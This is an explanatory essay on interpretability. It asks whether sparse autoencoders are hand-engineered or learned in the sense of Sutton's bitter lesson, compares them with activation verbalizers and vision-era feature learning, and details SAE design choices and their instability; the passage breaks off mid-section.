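# Are sparse autoencoders hand-engineered or learned interpretability methods?

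## Sparse autoencoders, activation verbalizers and the bitter lesson

Sparse autoencoders and activation verbalizers are interpretability tools, used to find out what happens inside a large language model between its input and output text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that splits a language model's internal state into many components, nearly all of them inactive at any moment, so that people can examine the few active ones. An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe a model's internal state in words.

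Some researchers who build verbalizers defend them with an argument that the computer scientist Richard Sutton made about AI research in 2019 and called the bitter lesson. He argued that methods that use growing amounts of computation eventually beat methods that rely on what researchers know about the problem. On this view, verbalizers will win because they can make use of more computation. Although people design SAEs, the more established tool, an SAE learns its components from data, often a great deal of it, and its designers do not choose what those components will be. Whether the bitter lesson counts against SAEs therefore depends on what "hand-engineered" and "learned" mean when both tools are neural networks.

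### Activations and two ways of reading them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 numbers. Activations contain all the information the model carries from one layer to the next, so they are the natural place to look for information that never appears in the output. We call the model being studied the target model.

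Reading an activation one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron (one computing unit within a layer) often responds to several unrelated things, such as a fragment of program code and a family name. Researchers call this polysemanticity. The usual explanation is that a model represents more features, meaning properties of the text or the situation, than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each feature a direction that runs across many neurons and letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. If this is right, the meaningful units are directions, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

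An SAE turns one activation into a code, a much longer list of numbers of which only a few are non-zero. Each entry in the code is a latent, and each latent has its own direction in the space of activations. The full set of directions is the SAE's dictionary. Adding up the directions of the active latents, each in proportion to its strength, gives an approximation of the original activation, and training adjusts the network until the approximation is close. No one specifies what a latent should stand for. Researchers find that out afterwards by reading the texts on which it is active, or by having another language model read them and write a label.

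A verbalizer takes in activations and outputs text. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) develops one kind, the activation oracle (AO), from an earlier technique called LatentQA. The user gives the oracle activations from a target model and a question in ordinary English, and the oracle answers it. In one test, the target model had been trained to play Taboo by giving hints about a secret word without ever stating it. When asked for the word, the oracle got it right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes another kind of verbalizer, which needs no question. It trains two models together, one to turn an activation into a written description and the other to turn that description back into an activation.

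### Sutton's essay

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and by a wide margin. Sutton's explanation is that the cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers tend to work as though the computation available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge of the domain would be one of the only ways to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and systems that can use it outperform those that can't.

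Sutton draws his evidence from four fields. In chess, most researchers had pursued programs based on human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Sutton recalls those researchers objecting that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people play. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later, with programs that also learned to evaluate positions by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, while others used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that did much more computation. The statistical entrants won, and deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and even more on computation. In computer vision, researchers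 used to look for edges, generalized cylinders or SIFT features, which describe small patches of an image using a fixed recipe. Deep neural networks have since replaced all of these methods.

In each case, Sutton finds that researchers first build their knowledge into a system, which always helps in the short term and is personally satisfying. Then progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way. The breakthrough eventually comes from people who take the opposite approach and scale up search and learning, the two methods that seem to him to scale without limit. He concludes that because the contents of minds are endlessly complex, researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about things like space, objects or symmetries, and should "build in only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". He wants systems that can make discoveries,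 rather than ones that contain their makers' discoveries.

The essay is less absolute than the slogan it became. Sutton grants that using human knowledge and using computation need not conflict. He thinks they conflict in practice because time spent on one is time not spent on the other, and because built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method until it can no longer take advantage of more computation. But he also writes that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain invariances, which are assumptions about images that designers supplied, so a built-in assumption does not by itself make a method fail. The lesson also generalizes from past cases where success was easy to judge, such as whether a chess program won or a transcript was correct. Explanations of activations rarely come with a score of that kind.

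### How the lesson entered interpretability

The most direct application of the bitter lesson is in Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a blog post that accompanies the paper of the same name. *Activation Oracles* gives scalability as one reason the oracles are promising, calling them "a bitter lesson-compliant approach to interpreting activations". The oracles improved as the team added more examples and more kinds of task to the training data, so more and better data might improve them further.

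Karvonen and colleagues contrast AOs with "complex, specialized methods", and their examples include two of the early papers on SAEs. The main text of the paper does not use the phrase "bitter lesson", but this is probably as close as the literature on verbalizers comes to grouping SAEs with the hand-engineered methods Sutton criticised. The complaint is that existing tools need special adaptation to each new problem. In the secret-word test and two similar ones, other researchers had optimised the rival pipelines by hand for each task, with SAEs as one tool among several, whereas the oracle needed only a question. The complaint is therefore about the handwork needed to apply a tool, not about how an SAE's dictionary is made. Where the paper describes SAEs directly, it says they decompose activations into "learned features".

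The blog post is even clearer. In it, the researchers class SAEs as unsupervised and "lightweight", and list two advantages over AOs: an SAE takes almost no compute to run, and it can in principle list everything in an activation, including things nobody thought to ask about. They criticize SAEs for describing every activation in terms of a fixed set of concepts, while an AO can use all of natural language. This criticism is about what an SAE can express, so it could apply even to a dictionary made without any human engineering.

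*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) also reaches the bitter lesson, but by a different argument and with a different target. The paper contrasts its system with "hand-designed agents", which are general-purpose language models that researchers equip with tools to form and test hypotheses about a network's components. It objects that the quality of such an agent depends on an off-the-shelf model that nobody trained for interpretability, and proposes training a system directly to predict the target model's behaviour from its activations. The paper describes SAEs as a common way of *learning* concept dictionaries and says that SAEs and related methods directly inspired its own encoder. It uses the word "hand-crafted" for the concepts in early concept bottleneck models, not for SAEs. Those models must route their predictions through a list of concepts that people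 wrote beforehand.

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of that paper, makes the general case in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*. He wants researchers to pick a task, such as predicting the effects of an intervention, that a system could do well only if it had learned something important about a network's internal structure, and then to train an AI assistant on that task with a lot of data. Performance on the task also provides a score, which explanations usually lack. He writes that the approach "feels most aligned with the bitter lesson", though he offers this as an aesthetic remark after his main arguments. He argues against "pragmatic" interpretability, which ties research to measurable safety tasks, and "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at a complete understanding of a network from the bottom up. He doesn't argue against SAEs as such, and would keep sparse features because humans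 can inspect them, but he rejects the idea that their value lies in solving superposition.

Users of activation oracles sometimes draw the line between hand-engineered and learned methods differently. One account contrasts the bitter-lesson approach with designing probes (small classifiers that detect one chosen property in an activation) and analysing circuits (tracing the parts of a network that produce a behaviour). The bitter-lesson approach is to train on activations, questions and answers, and hope for the kind of broad generalisation that language models have shown elsewhere. But probes are also trained, and a person designs only the question and the set of labelled examples. Activation oracles have also fallen short of the hoped-for generalisation in some tests. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports that the publicly released oracles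 for Qwen3, a family of open models, often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and gave confident but fabricated details when asked to be more specific.

None of these researchers calls SAEs hand-engineered. Readers infer it because Sutton's essay contrasts two approaches, advocates of verbalizers claim one of them, and SAEs, as the best-known alternative, seem to belong to the other. The advocates themselves contrast verbalizers with task-specific pipelines, agents assembled from off-the-shelf models, and rival research programmes.

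The inference looks weaker still given that Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability techniques, also appeals to the bitter lesson. Goodfire wants to use these techniques to control what a model learns during training. Its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* denies any plan to hard-wire human preconceptions into models and says that the programme is "on the right side of the Bitter Lesson", since it puts more computation into backpropagation, the general procedure by which neural networks learn. The essay's worked example uses an SAE. A model trains on a text that does simple mathematics in the voice of a pirate, and the SAE breaks the resulting update into labelled components, so that a developer could in principle keep the mathematics and discard the pirate voice. Goodfire claims the lesson for the programme, not for SAEs, and professes no attachment to any one technique.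 Even so, it would be odd for Goodfire to demonstrate the programme with an SAE if it regarded SAEs as the modern equivalent of hand-written chess heuristics.

### The argument, and the trouble with it

Set out in steps, the argument that readers take from all this is:

1. General methods that make use of computation overtake methods that rest on built-in human knowledge.
2. SAEs rest on built-in human knowledge.
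3. Verbalizers are general methods that make use of computation.
4. Therefore verbalizers will overtake SAEs.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion doesn't fully follow, because one method can only overtake another at a particular task. Both kinds of chess program had the same task, but the uses of SAEs and oracles only partly overlap, and the Anthropic researchers present AOs as a complement to other methods. They also warn that an oracle may work out an answer that the target model never represented. For example, a target might represent various facts about a user without combining them into the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess demographics might combine them itself and report the conclusion as if the target had already represented it. Verbalizers could therefore be much better than SAEs at answering questions and still not do everything SAEs do.

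The claim that SAEs rest on built-in human knowledge is a larger problem, because SAEs are trained too. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE that learned 16 million latents, none of them specified by hand, from GPT-4's activations on 40 billion tokens of text. The paper's measures of feature quality generally improved as the autoencoders grew. Activation oracles were trained on about 65 million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth as much, and training the oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours on a single high-end graphics processor or the equivalent. This comparison somewhat overstates how much more training SAEs involve, since an oracle starts as a copy of a language model and so benefits from all the computation used to train that model. But if Sutton's lesson favors methods that learn from large amounts of data,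 it arguably favors SAEs too.

Verbalizers also involve many human decisions. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make oracles less vague and less prone to hallucination. They trained on text that the target model had generated, improved the set of training conversations, fed in activations from more layers, and changed the formula for inserting activations into the oracle. They describe the gains in capability as marginal and the gains in ease of use as substantial. The presence of designers' choices therefore can't be what separates verbalizers from sparse autoencoders, though such ordinary engineering hardly shows that oracles are hand-made.

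A defender of the argument can still point out that an SAE's designers choose the form of its answer. They decide beforehand that an activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list, and training only fills in the list. This assumption resembles the simple ways of thinking about the contents of minds that Sutton told researchers to stop looking for. It also resembles convolution, an assumption about form that designers built into vision networks and kept as those networks displaced SIFT. Sutton gives no rule for telling these two kinds of assumption apart.

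## How computer vision used the words "hand-engineered" and "learned"

The history of computer vision nearly provides a test for distinguishing hand-engineered methods from learned ones. Researchers designed image features by hand, used algorithms to learn them from unlabelled images, and later trained whole networks on labelled images. They sometimes evaluated these approaches on the same benchmarks.

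A computer receives an image as a grid of brightness values, and it is hard to decide directly from those values whether the picture shows a leopard. Vision systems therefore used to work in two stages. The first turned the pixels into a more informative list of numbers, and the second trained a classifier to predict a category from that list. Vision researchers call these numbers features, which is a looser sense of the word than when it refers to properties that a language model represents. The second stage almost always involved learning, so the argument over hand-engineering was about the first stage.

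### A descriptor written by hand

The histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) is a typical hand-engineered descriptor. To compute it, a program measures how brightness changes at each pixel. Suppose a pixel's right and left neighbours have brightness 120 and 80, and the neighbours below and above have 80 and 50. The horizontal change is 40 and the vertical change is 30, so the overall change is √(40² + 30²) = 50, at an angle of about 37 degrees. The program divides the image into cells, commonly eight pixels by eight, and gives each cell nine bins covering 20 degrees each. In the simplest version, this pixel adds 50 to its cell's bin for 20 to 40 degrees. After the program has done this for all 64 pixels, the nine totals show how much edge the cell contains in each direction. Finally, the program rescales the totals within each group of neighbouring cells so that dim and bright photographs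 of the same object give similar numbers.

Every step reflects something a person knew about images. Outlines identify objects better than absolute brightness does, an edge that shifts by a pixel is still the same edge, and lighting varies for reasons unrelated to the object. Designers can tune the number of bins by experiment, but the formula stays the same whether the system is used on photos of cats or on X-rays. SIFT, the descriptor in Sutton's example, also summarises the directions of edges. *Demystifying Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Coates, 2012) describes such features as the work of expert practitioners, who encode prior knowledge about the task in them.

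### Dictionaries learned from image patches

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, took a different route to edges. They wanted to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular positions and angles. They assumed that a small image patch I is a weighted sum of patterns φᵢ, with weights aᵢ that change from one patch to the next, and looked for the patterns that minimise

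E = Σ [I(x,y) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x,y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the squared error in rebuilding the patch, summed over its pixels. The second is a penalty that is lower when a few weights are large and the rest are near zero. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and σ is a scaling constant. Olshausen and Field tried several penalty functions S, including the absolute value, and got similar results. For each patch, their algorithm found the weights that minimized the sum of the two terms, given the current patterns. It then adjusted the patterns slightly to reduce the average of that sum over many patches.

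They trained 192 patterns, initially random, on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of scenery in the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches, the vast majority of the patterns had become small, oriented and tuned to one scale, much like the edge detectors in the cortex, although E has no term for edges. Principal components analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which the data vary most, gave patterns spread over the whole patch.

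Olshausen and Field also ran the same algorithm on artificial images. It recovered pixels from images made of scattered pixels, and gratings from images made of striped gratings. The dictionary is learned in the sense that it changes with the images, whereas HOG's formula stays the same. The researchers still chose the form of the answer, a sum with few active terms, because they conjectured that natural images have sparse structure. They weren't surprised that the algorithm found edges in natural images, since they knew that natural scenes are full of them.

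An SAE applies much the same idea to a language model's activations, and vision researchers were already using sparse autoencoders on images by 2011. *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Coates, Lee and Ng, 2011) lists them among "off-the-shelf feature learning algorithms". The system in that paper learned a dictionary from unlabelled patches, applied it at every position in an image, and added up the results over each quarter of the image. It used labels only at the end, to train a simple classifier. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) cites 2011 work by Coates and Ng as an ancestor of today's SAEs. So in the vocabulary of computer vision, an SAE is a learned method.

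Coates and colleagues also found something like the bitter lesson among the learned methods. Their best results came from K-means, a very simple algorithm that groups similar patches and uses the centre of each group as a dictionary entry. K-means was fast, so they could use more entries. The number of entries and the spacing of the patches mattered as much as the choice of learning algorithm.

### Training on the labels

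A network that learned its features differently outperformed these dictionaries in 2012. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained an eight-layer network on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained all the layers together, with no separate first stage, using backpropagation to make the correct label for each photograph more probable. This is end-to-end training, in which every part of a system learns directly from the task it will perform.

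The methods can be compared on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten categories:

| What the classifier received | Did labels shape the features? | Accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | No features | 37.3% | Coates and colleagues |
| Sparse autoencoder, 1,600 entries | No | 73.4% | Coates and colleagues |
| K-means, 4,000 entries | No | 79.6% | Coates and colleagues |
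| Several layers of unsupervised features | No | 82.0% | Coates and Ng |
| Four-layer network trained end to end | Yes | 89% | Krizhevsky and colleagues |

The fourth row, from *Selecting Receptive Fields in Deep Networks* (Coates and Ng, 2011), helps address the objection that the end-to-end network may have won because it had more layers. Adding layers trained without labels raised the score by only a few points. The comparison still isn't controlled, since the systems differed in many other ways.

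The better-known result is from ImageNet, the source of the 1.2 million photographs. On the 2010 test set, the network's first guess was wrong 37.5% of the time, compared with 47.1% for the winner of that year's contest and 45.7% for the previous best published result. The 2012 contest counted an error when the correct label was missing from a system's five best guesses. By averaging the predictions of several networks, Krizhevsky and colleagues got an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

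These figures are weaker evidence about learned dictionaries than they seem. Krizhevsky and colleagues describe the 2010 winner as an average of six sparse-coding models, but the team that built it describes a hybrid in *Large-scale Image Classification* (Lin, Lv and colleagues, 2011). Their system computed two hand-written descriptors, HOG and one for texture, on patches of each image. It then encoded these descriptors with a dictionary learned by K-means and trained a classifier on the result. The end-to-end network therefore beat a system that applied a learned dictionary to hand-written descriptors.

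Lin and colleagues also had plenty of computation by the standards of the time. They spread the work over 20 machines and produced feature sets of up to 1.37 terabytes. But the HOG formula stayed the same however much computation they used, and training on the labels could improve only the final classifier, whereas it could improve every layer of the network that beat their system.

That matters because rebuilding an image is a proxy objective for recognising what is in it, meaning that the method is trained to improve something other than what its users want. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that autoencoders trained on raw pixels, without labels, tend to match images with similar patterns of edges, whether or not the images show similar things. So a fully learned method can still be overtaken by one trained directly on the task. If the history of vision counts against SAEs, it is because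 their training rewards reconstruction and sparsity rather than good explanations, and this argument applies whether or not SAEs are hand-engineered.

Many of the filters in the winning network's first layer also became detectors for edges at particular angles, while others detected blobs of colour. The network's success therefore did not show that the earlier researchers had been wrong about edges. HOG, the sparse code and the end-to-end network all begin by measuring oriented edges, so "hand-engineered" and "learned" must describe how a system came to detect certain features, not which features it detects.

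### What the designers kept

Vision systems trained end to end still contained human knowledge. An inductive bias is anything in a method, other than the data, that makes it favour some solutions over others, and convolution gave the 2012 network a strong one. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image. This assumes that nearby pixels are the most closely related and that a pattern useful in one place is useful elsewhere. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that even ImageNet was too small to specify the problem of recognising objects, so the model needed "lots of prior knowledge to compensate for all the data we don't have". They expected convolution to lower the best achievable performance only slightly, and it left the network with far fewer connections to train.

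Krizhevsky and colleagues also put knowledge into the data. They trained on shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph, since a mirrored dog is still a dog. Without these copies, the network overfitted so badly that they would have had to use a much smaller network. They also varied the colour and intensity of the lighting, which cut the error rate by more than a percentage point. Yet in a prologue to the 2017 reprint, they reached much the same conclusion as Sutton would two years later, and evidently saw no conflict between it and their use of convolution. To that extent, the choice between building in knowledge and learning from data is a false one. Every learning method has some inductive bias, and what matters is whether that bias still helps as data and computation grow.

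It may be hard to predict which biases will last. *Bias is the Absence of Data*, an undated personal blog post and so a weak source, discusses a recent vision model that matches points between images. According to the post, the model could do without a built-in table of similarities between the two images, which had seemed the more obviously useful assumption. But it still needed a built-in procedure for refining its answer step by step, and its error rate nearly doubled without one. The same uncertainty applies to an SAE's assumption of sparsity.

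Human knowledge also enters through the training data. Sutton's "bitter lesson" warns researchers against building their own knowledge into systems, but not against training on what other people know. In chess and Go, a program can generate its own data by playing, but language models need text that people have written. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, argues that scaling up language models has therefore increased their dependence on human knowledge. In her view, synthetic text doesn't remove this dependence, because the model that generates it also learned from people. She compares selecting training data to suit particular benchmarks with the older practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand, except that researchers now collect hundreds of examples for each rule. She also quotes a 2025 interview in which Sutton called it "an interesting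 question" whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson.

Rogers's argument doesn't refute the lesson as Sutton stated it, because a dataset is different from a hand-written formula, and a general method can absorb more data. But it makes verbalizers an awkward example of a method free of human knowledge. A verbalizer inherits everything that its starting language model learned from human writing. An SAE starts from random or nearly random numbers and is trained only on activations, although these come from a model trained on human text. If methods were judged by how little human knowledge goes into the interpretability tool itself, the SAE would probably rank ahead of the verbalizer.

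### Where the comparison with vision breaks down

End-to-end training won in vision partly because people had labelled the images. ImageNet's creators paid online workers to label over 15 million photographs, and Krizhevsky and colleagues call this dataset "the essential missing ingredient". Researchers had known how to train layered networks since the 1980s, but lacked the labels and the computation to make deep ones work well. The labels also gave researchers an agreed way to score their systems.

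Interpretability has such labels for some purposes. Peng and colleagues separate tasks that begin with a known concept from tasks that aim to discover an unknown one. With a known concept, researchers can collect examples and count mistakes. Peng and colleagues report that Kantamneni and colleagues did this for 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A simple classifier trained on SAE codes did no better than one trained directly on the activations. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four simple alternatives detected them better than an SAE did. Peng and colleagues suspect that this is because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the activation it approximates. So where labels exist, interpretability seems to be repeating the second step in the history of vision, with direct training on the task beating the use of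 a separately trained dictionary.

Discovery is different because nobody can label examples of a concept nobody has thought of. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs remain useful here, for example to list the concepts a language model represents while doing addition. Without labels, researchers can't train a method end to end for discovery unless they find a substitute, such as the prediction tasks Steinhardt proposes or questions about activations whose answers they already know. A verbalizer trained on such questions has an advantage over an SAE when users ask similar ones, but when they ask about something no one has labelled, its training task is also only a proxy.

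## What a sparse autoencoder learns and what its designer fixes

Training an SAE takes no labels, only activations and a set of equations that its designer writes down beforehand.

### The equations and one training step

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a code z, and the decoder turns the code into an approximation of the activation, x̂:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

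The matrix E has one row of weights for each latent. Multiplying a row by the activation and adding the latent's bias, a number in b, gives a score. ReLU keeps positive scores and replaces negative ones with zero, so a latent is active when its score is positive. The columns of D are the latents' directions, and c is a vector that the decoder adds to every reconstruction. Training looks for the numbers that minimise

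L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

averaged over many activations. As in Olshausen and Field's objective for image patches, the two terms are a squared error and a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. Here it is the L1 penalty, which adds up the strengths of all the latents. A latent that barely helps the reconstruction still adds to the penalty, so training switches most latents off on most activations. The main difference is that Olshausen and Field's algorithm searched for the best weights for each patch, whereas an SAE's encoder computes the code in a single pass.

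Other SAEs enforce sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps the k highest scores for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some activations can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent during training and sets any score below it to zero.

Training starts from random numbers. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a program draws each direction at random, scales it to length 1, copies it into the matching row of the encoder and sets the biases to zero. In a typical training step, described by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the program picks 8,192 activations at random from a large store, and the SAE encodes and reconstructs them. Backpropagation then calculates how a small change to each weight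 would alter the loss, and the program adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 1), and the SAE reconstructs it using one active latent with direction (1, 0) and strength 3. The result is (3, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 1). The gradient of the squared error with respect to the direction is −2 × 3 × (0, 1) = (0, −6), so a step with a learning rate of 0.01 moves the direction to (1, 0.06). The program then scales it back to length 1, giving roughly (0.998, 0.060), which points slightly more towards the missing part. Without the rescaling, halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

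### Hypotheses that training cannot revise

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Each activation vector has 2,304 numbers, and each SAE had 73,728 latents, so training fitted about 340 million weights in E and D, plus the biases. The designers' choices fit in a short table, but each amounts to a hypothesis about the target model.

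| What the designer fixes | Setting on Gemma-2-2B | Hypothesis about the target model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear decoder | x̂ = Dz + c | Features are directions, and an activation is their sum |
| One-layer encoder | One weighted sum and a cut-off per latent | It is possible to detect each feature without checking which others are present |
| Form of sparsity | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, or ReLU with an L1 penalty | Only a few features are present at once (the forms differ over what "few" means) |
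| Degree of sparsity | 80 to 320 active latents | A token involves about this many features |
| Width | 73,728 latents | There are about this many features worth telling apart |
| Layer | 12 of 26 | The features of interest are all present at one point in the network |
| Training text | 500 million tokens of web text | The features that matter occur in this text, and often |
| Squared error | Same for all activations | The larger a part of the activation, the more it matters |

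Designers can test some of these choices by training several SAEs and comparing them, as Korznikov and colleagues did with five degrees of sparsity, but training can't change any of them within a single run. An SAE can only output a sum of directions, even if the activation contains something that isn't one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) discusses concepts that form a curved shape in activation space. The days of the week, for example, might lie around a circle. An SAE can cover such a shape only with a group of latents whose directions span the space around it. Someone reading the latents one at a time could easily miss that they belong together.

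The designer's choice of width partly determines how specific an SAE's latents are. Where a small SAE has one general latent, a larger one may have several specific ones. The training text also matters. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Cho and colleagues, who found that SAEs trained on text generated by the target model gave more consistent dictionaries than SAEs trained on outside text.

### How the penalty decides what counts as one unit

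Suppose the dictionary for the earlier activation (3, 1) contains three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1)/√10, which is parallel to the activation. The SAE can reconstruct the activation exactly in two ways. It can use the first two latents with strengths 3 and 1, for an L1 penalty of 3 + 1 = 4, or the third, merged latent alone with strength √10, for a penalty of about 3.16. The reconstruction error is zero either way, so the merged latent gives the lower loss. A TopK SAE with k = 2 has no L1 penalty and allows both codes, so its loss is the same for both. With k = 1, only the merged latent gives an exact reconstruction.

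If (1, 0) stands for "French" and (0, 1) for "city", the L1 penalty makes the SAE represent the activation with one feature, "French city", where the other code would use two. Both codes add up to the same vector, so nothing about this activation makes either one correct, and the designer's choice of penalty determines what counts as one unit.

The example generalizes because the length of a sum of vectors is never greater than the sum of their lengths. For any single activation, the L1 penalty is therefore lowest for one latent that points in its direction. An SAE's limited width prevents it from having a separate latent for every activation. When "French" and "city" also occur apart and in varying proportions, two reusable directions serve many activations better than one merged direction. The merged direction is the better use of a latent if they nearly always occur together. *From Approximation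 to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes that if two features always occur together, no method that only rewards reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

Something similar happens in real SAEs. A dictionary may contain one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The first latent then often stays off for "lion", even though it applies, because the "lion" latent can represent both the word and its first letter. Researchers call this feature absorption.

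### What the architecture can miss

The small example also shows a weakness of the one-layer encoder. Suppose the encoder's rows equal the three directions, as they do at the start of training. The scores for (3, 1) are then 3, 1 and 3.16. A TopK encoder with k = 2 keeps the merged latent and the "French" one, and the decoder adds them up to (6, 1), which counts the French part twice. A search would use only the merged latent, since it already accounts for the whole activation. The encoder can't do this because it computes each score without regard to the others.

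Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce this double counting, but it can't remove it. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that an SAE with such an encoder must fall short of the best sparse codes, even where compressed sensing theory guarantees that those codes are recoverable. They call the shortfall the amortisation gap, because the encoder applies one function to all activations instead of running a separate search for each. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that the gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return the best code for every activation.

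The one-layer encoder saves computation by removing search, one of the two methods that Sutton thinks scale without limit. It doesn't contain any knowledge of language. A designer who wanted to follow Sutton's advice could put the search back and keep the dictionary.

The form of sparsity a designer chooses also affects which features an SAE can miss. According to *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025), ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs assume that a flat boundary can separate activations that contain a feature from those that don't. TopK SAEs assume instead that features differ in angle and that each takes up the same number of dimensions. An SAE may entirely miss features that don't fit its assumptions, however much data it trains on. Choosing between TopK and JumpReLU is therefore partly a guess about the geometry of the target model.

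### Dictionaries that depend on the random seed

Neither the designer nor the data settles everything. SAEs start from random directions, and different starting points lead to different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. They matched each latent in one SAE with a latent in another, and counted the two as shared if both their encoder weights and their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

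Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents, trained on a very small model, Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest match in another SAE was nothing like it. The overlap rose with longer training but fell as the SAEs grew wider.

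The designer's choice of sparsity method affects how much an SAE's latents depend on the random seed. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. With an L1 penalty and a similar number of active latents, these figures were 81% and 0.3%. But the L1 version reconstructed activations less well. Its fraction of variance explained was 0.83, compared with 0.89 for TopK, on a scale where 0 means always guessing the mean activation and 1 means perfect recovery. A designer who picks TopK for its better reconstructions therefore gets a dictionary that depends more on the seed. Longer training made the TopK latents more stable, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

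The instability is less damaging than one would expect from the raw overlap. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents harmed reconstruction far less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents. The unstable latents also tended to span the same region of activation space in every run, so the SAEs often seem to have divided the same region along different axes.

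Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features the target model uses. The latents that change from seed to seed aren't hand-engineered, since nobody chose them the way people chose HOG's formula. But the data didn't determine them either, so describing that part of the dictionary as "learned from data" overstates the data's role.

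### Random directions as a control

If SAEs succeed because they discover a target model's features, an SAE with random directions should do much worse. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs with parts of the network frozen.

They began with artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 numbers and was the sum of, on average, about 20 of 3,200 features. The SAEs had the correct width and degree of sparsity. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs reached an FVE of 0.67 but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, where recovery meant a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were much more common than others, FVE rose to 0.71, and BatchTopK SAEs recovered 9% of the features and JumpReLU SAEs 7%, nearly all of them among the most common. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the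 right directions. TopK SAEs did better in this test, so not every type of SAE fails this way. The artificial features also occurred independently of one another, which real ones don't.

Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions on real activations. In the frozen-decoder version, the directions stayed at their random starting values and the rest of the SAE learned. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder's weights stayed random, while the directions and the cut-offs for activity could change. In the soft-frozen version, the encoder learned freely, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees.

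Besides FVE, they used three kinds of test. To test interpretability, they had one language model describe a latent after reading texts that activated it strongly. A second model used the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate the latent, and the score was its accuracy. Sparse probing measured how well a simple classifier could detect a concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text, from the one or five latents most associated with it. Guessing would score 0.50. To test causal editing, they copied the values of certain latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checked whether the target model now placed Paris in Japan while still stating that people there speak French. They averaged the scores for making the intended change and for leaving other facts alone.

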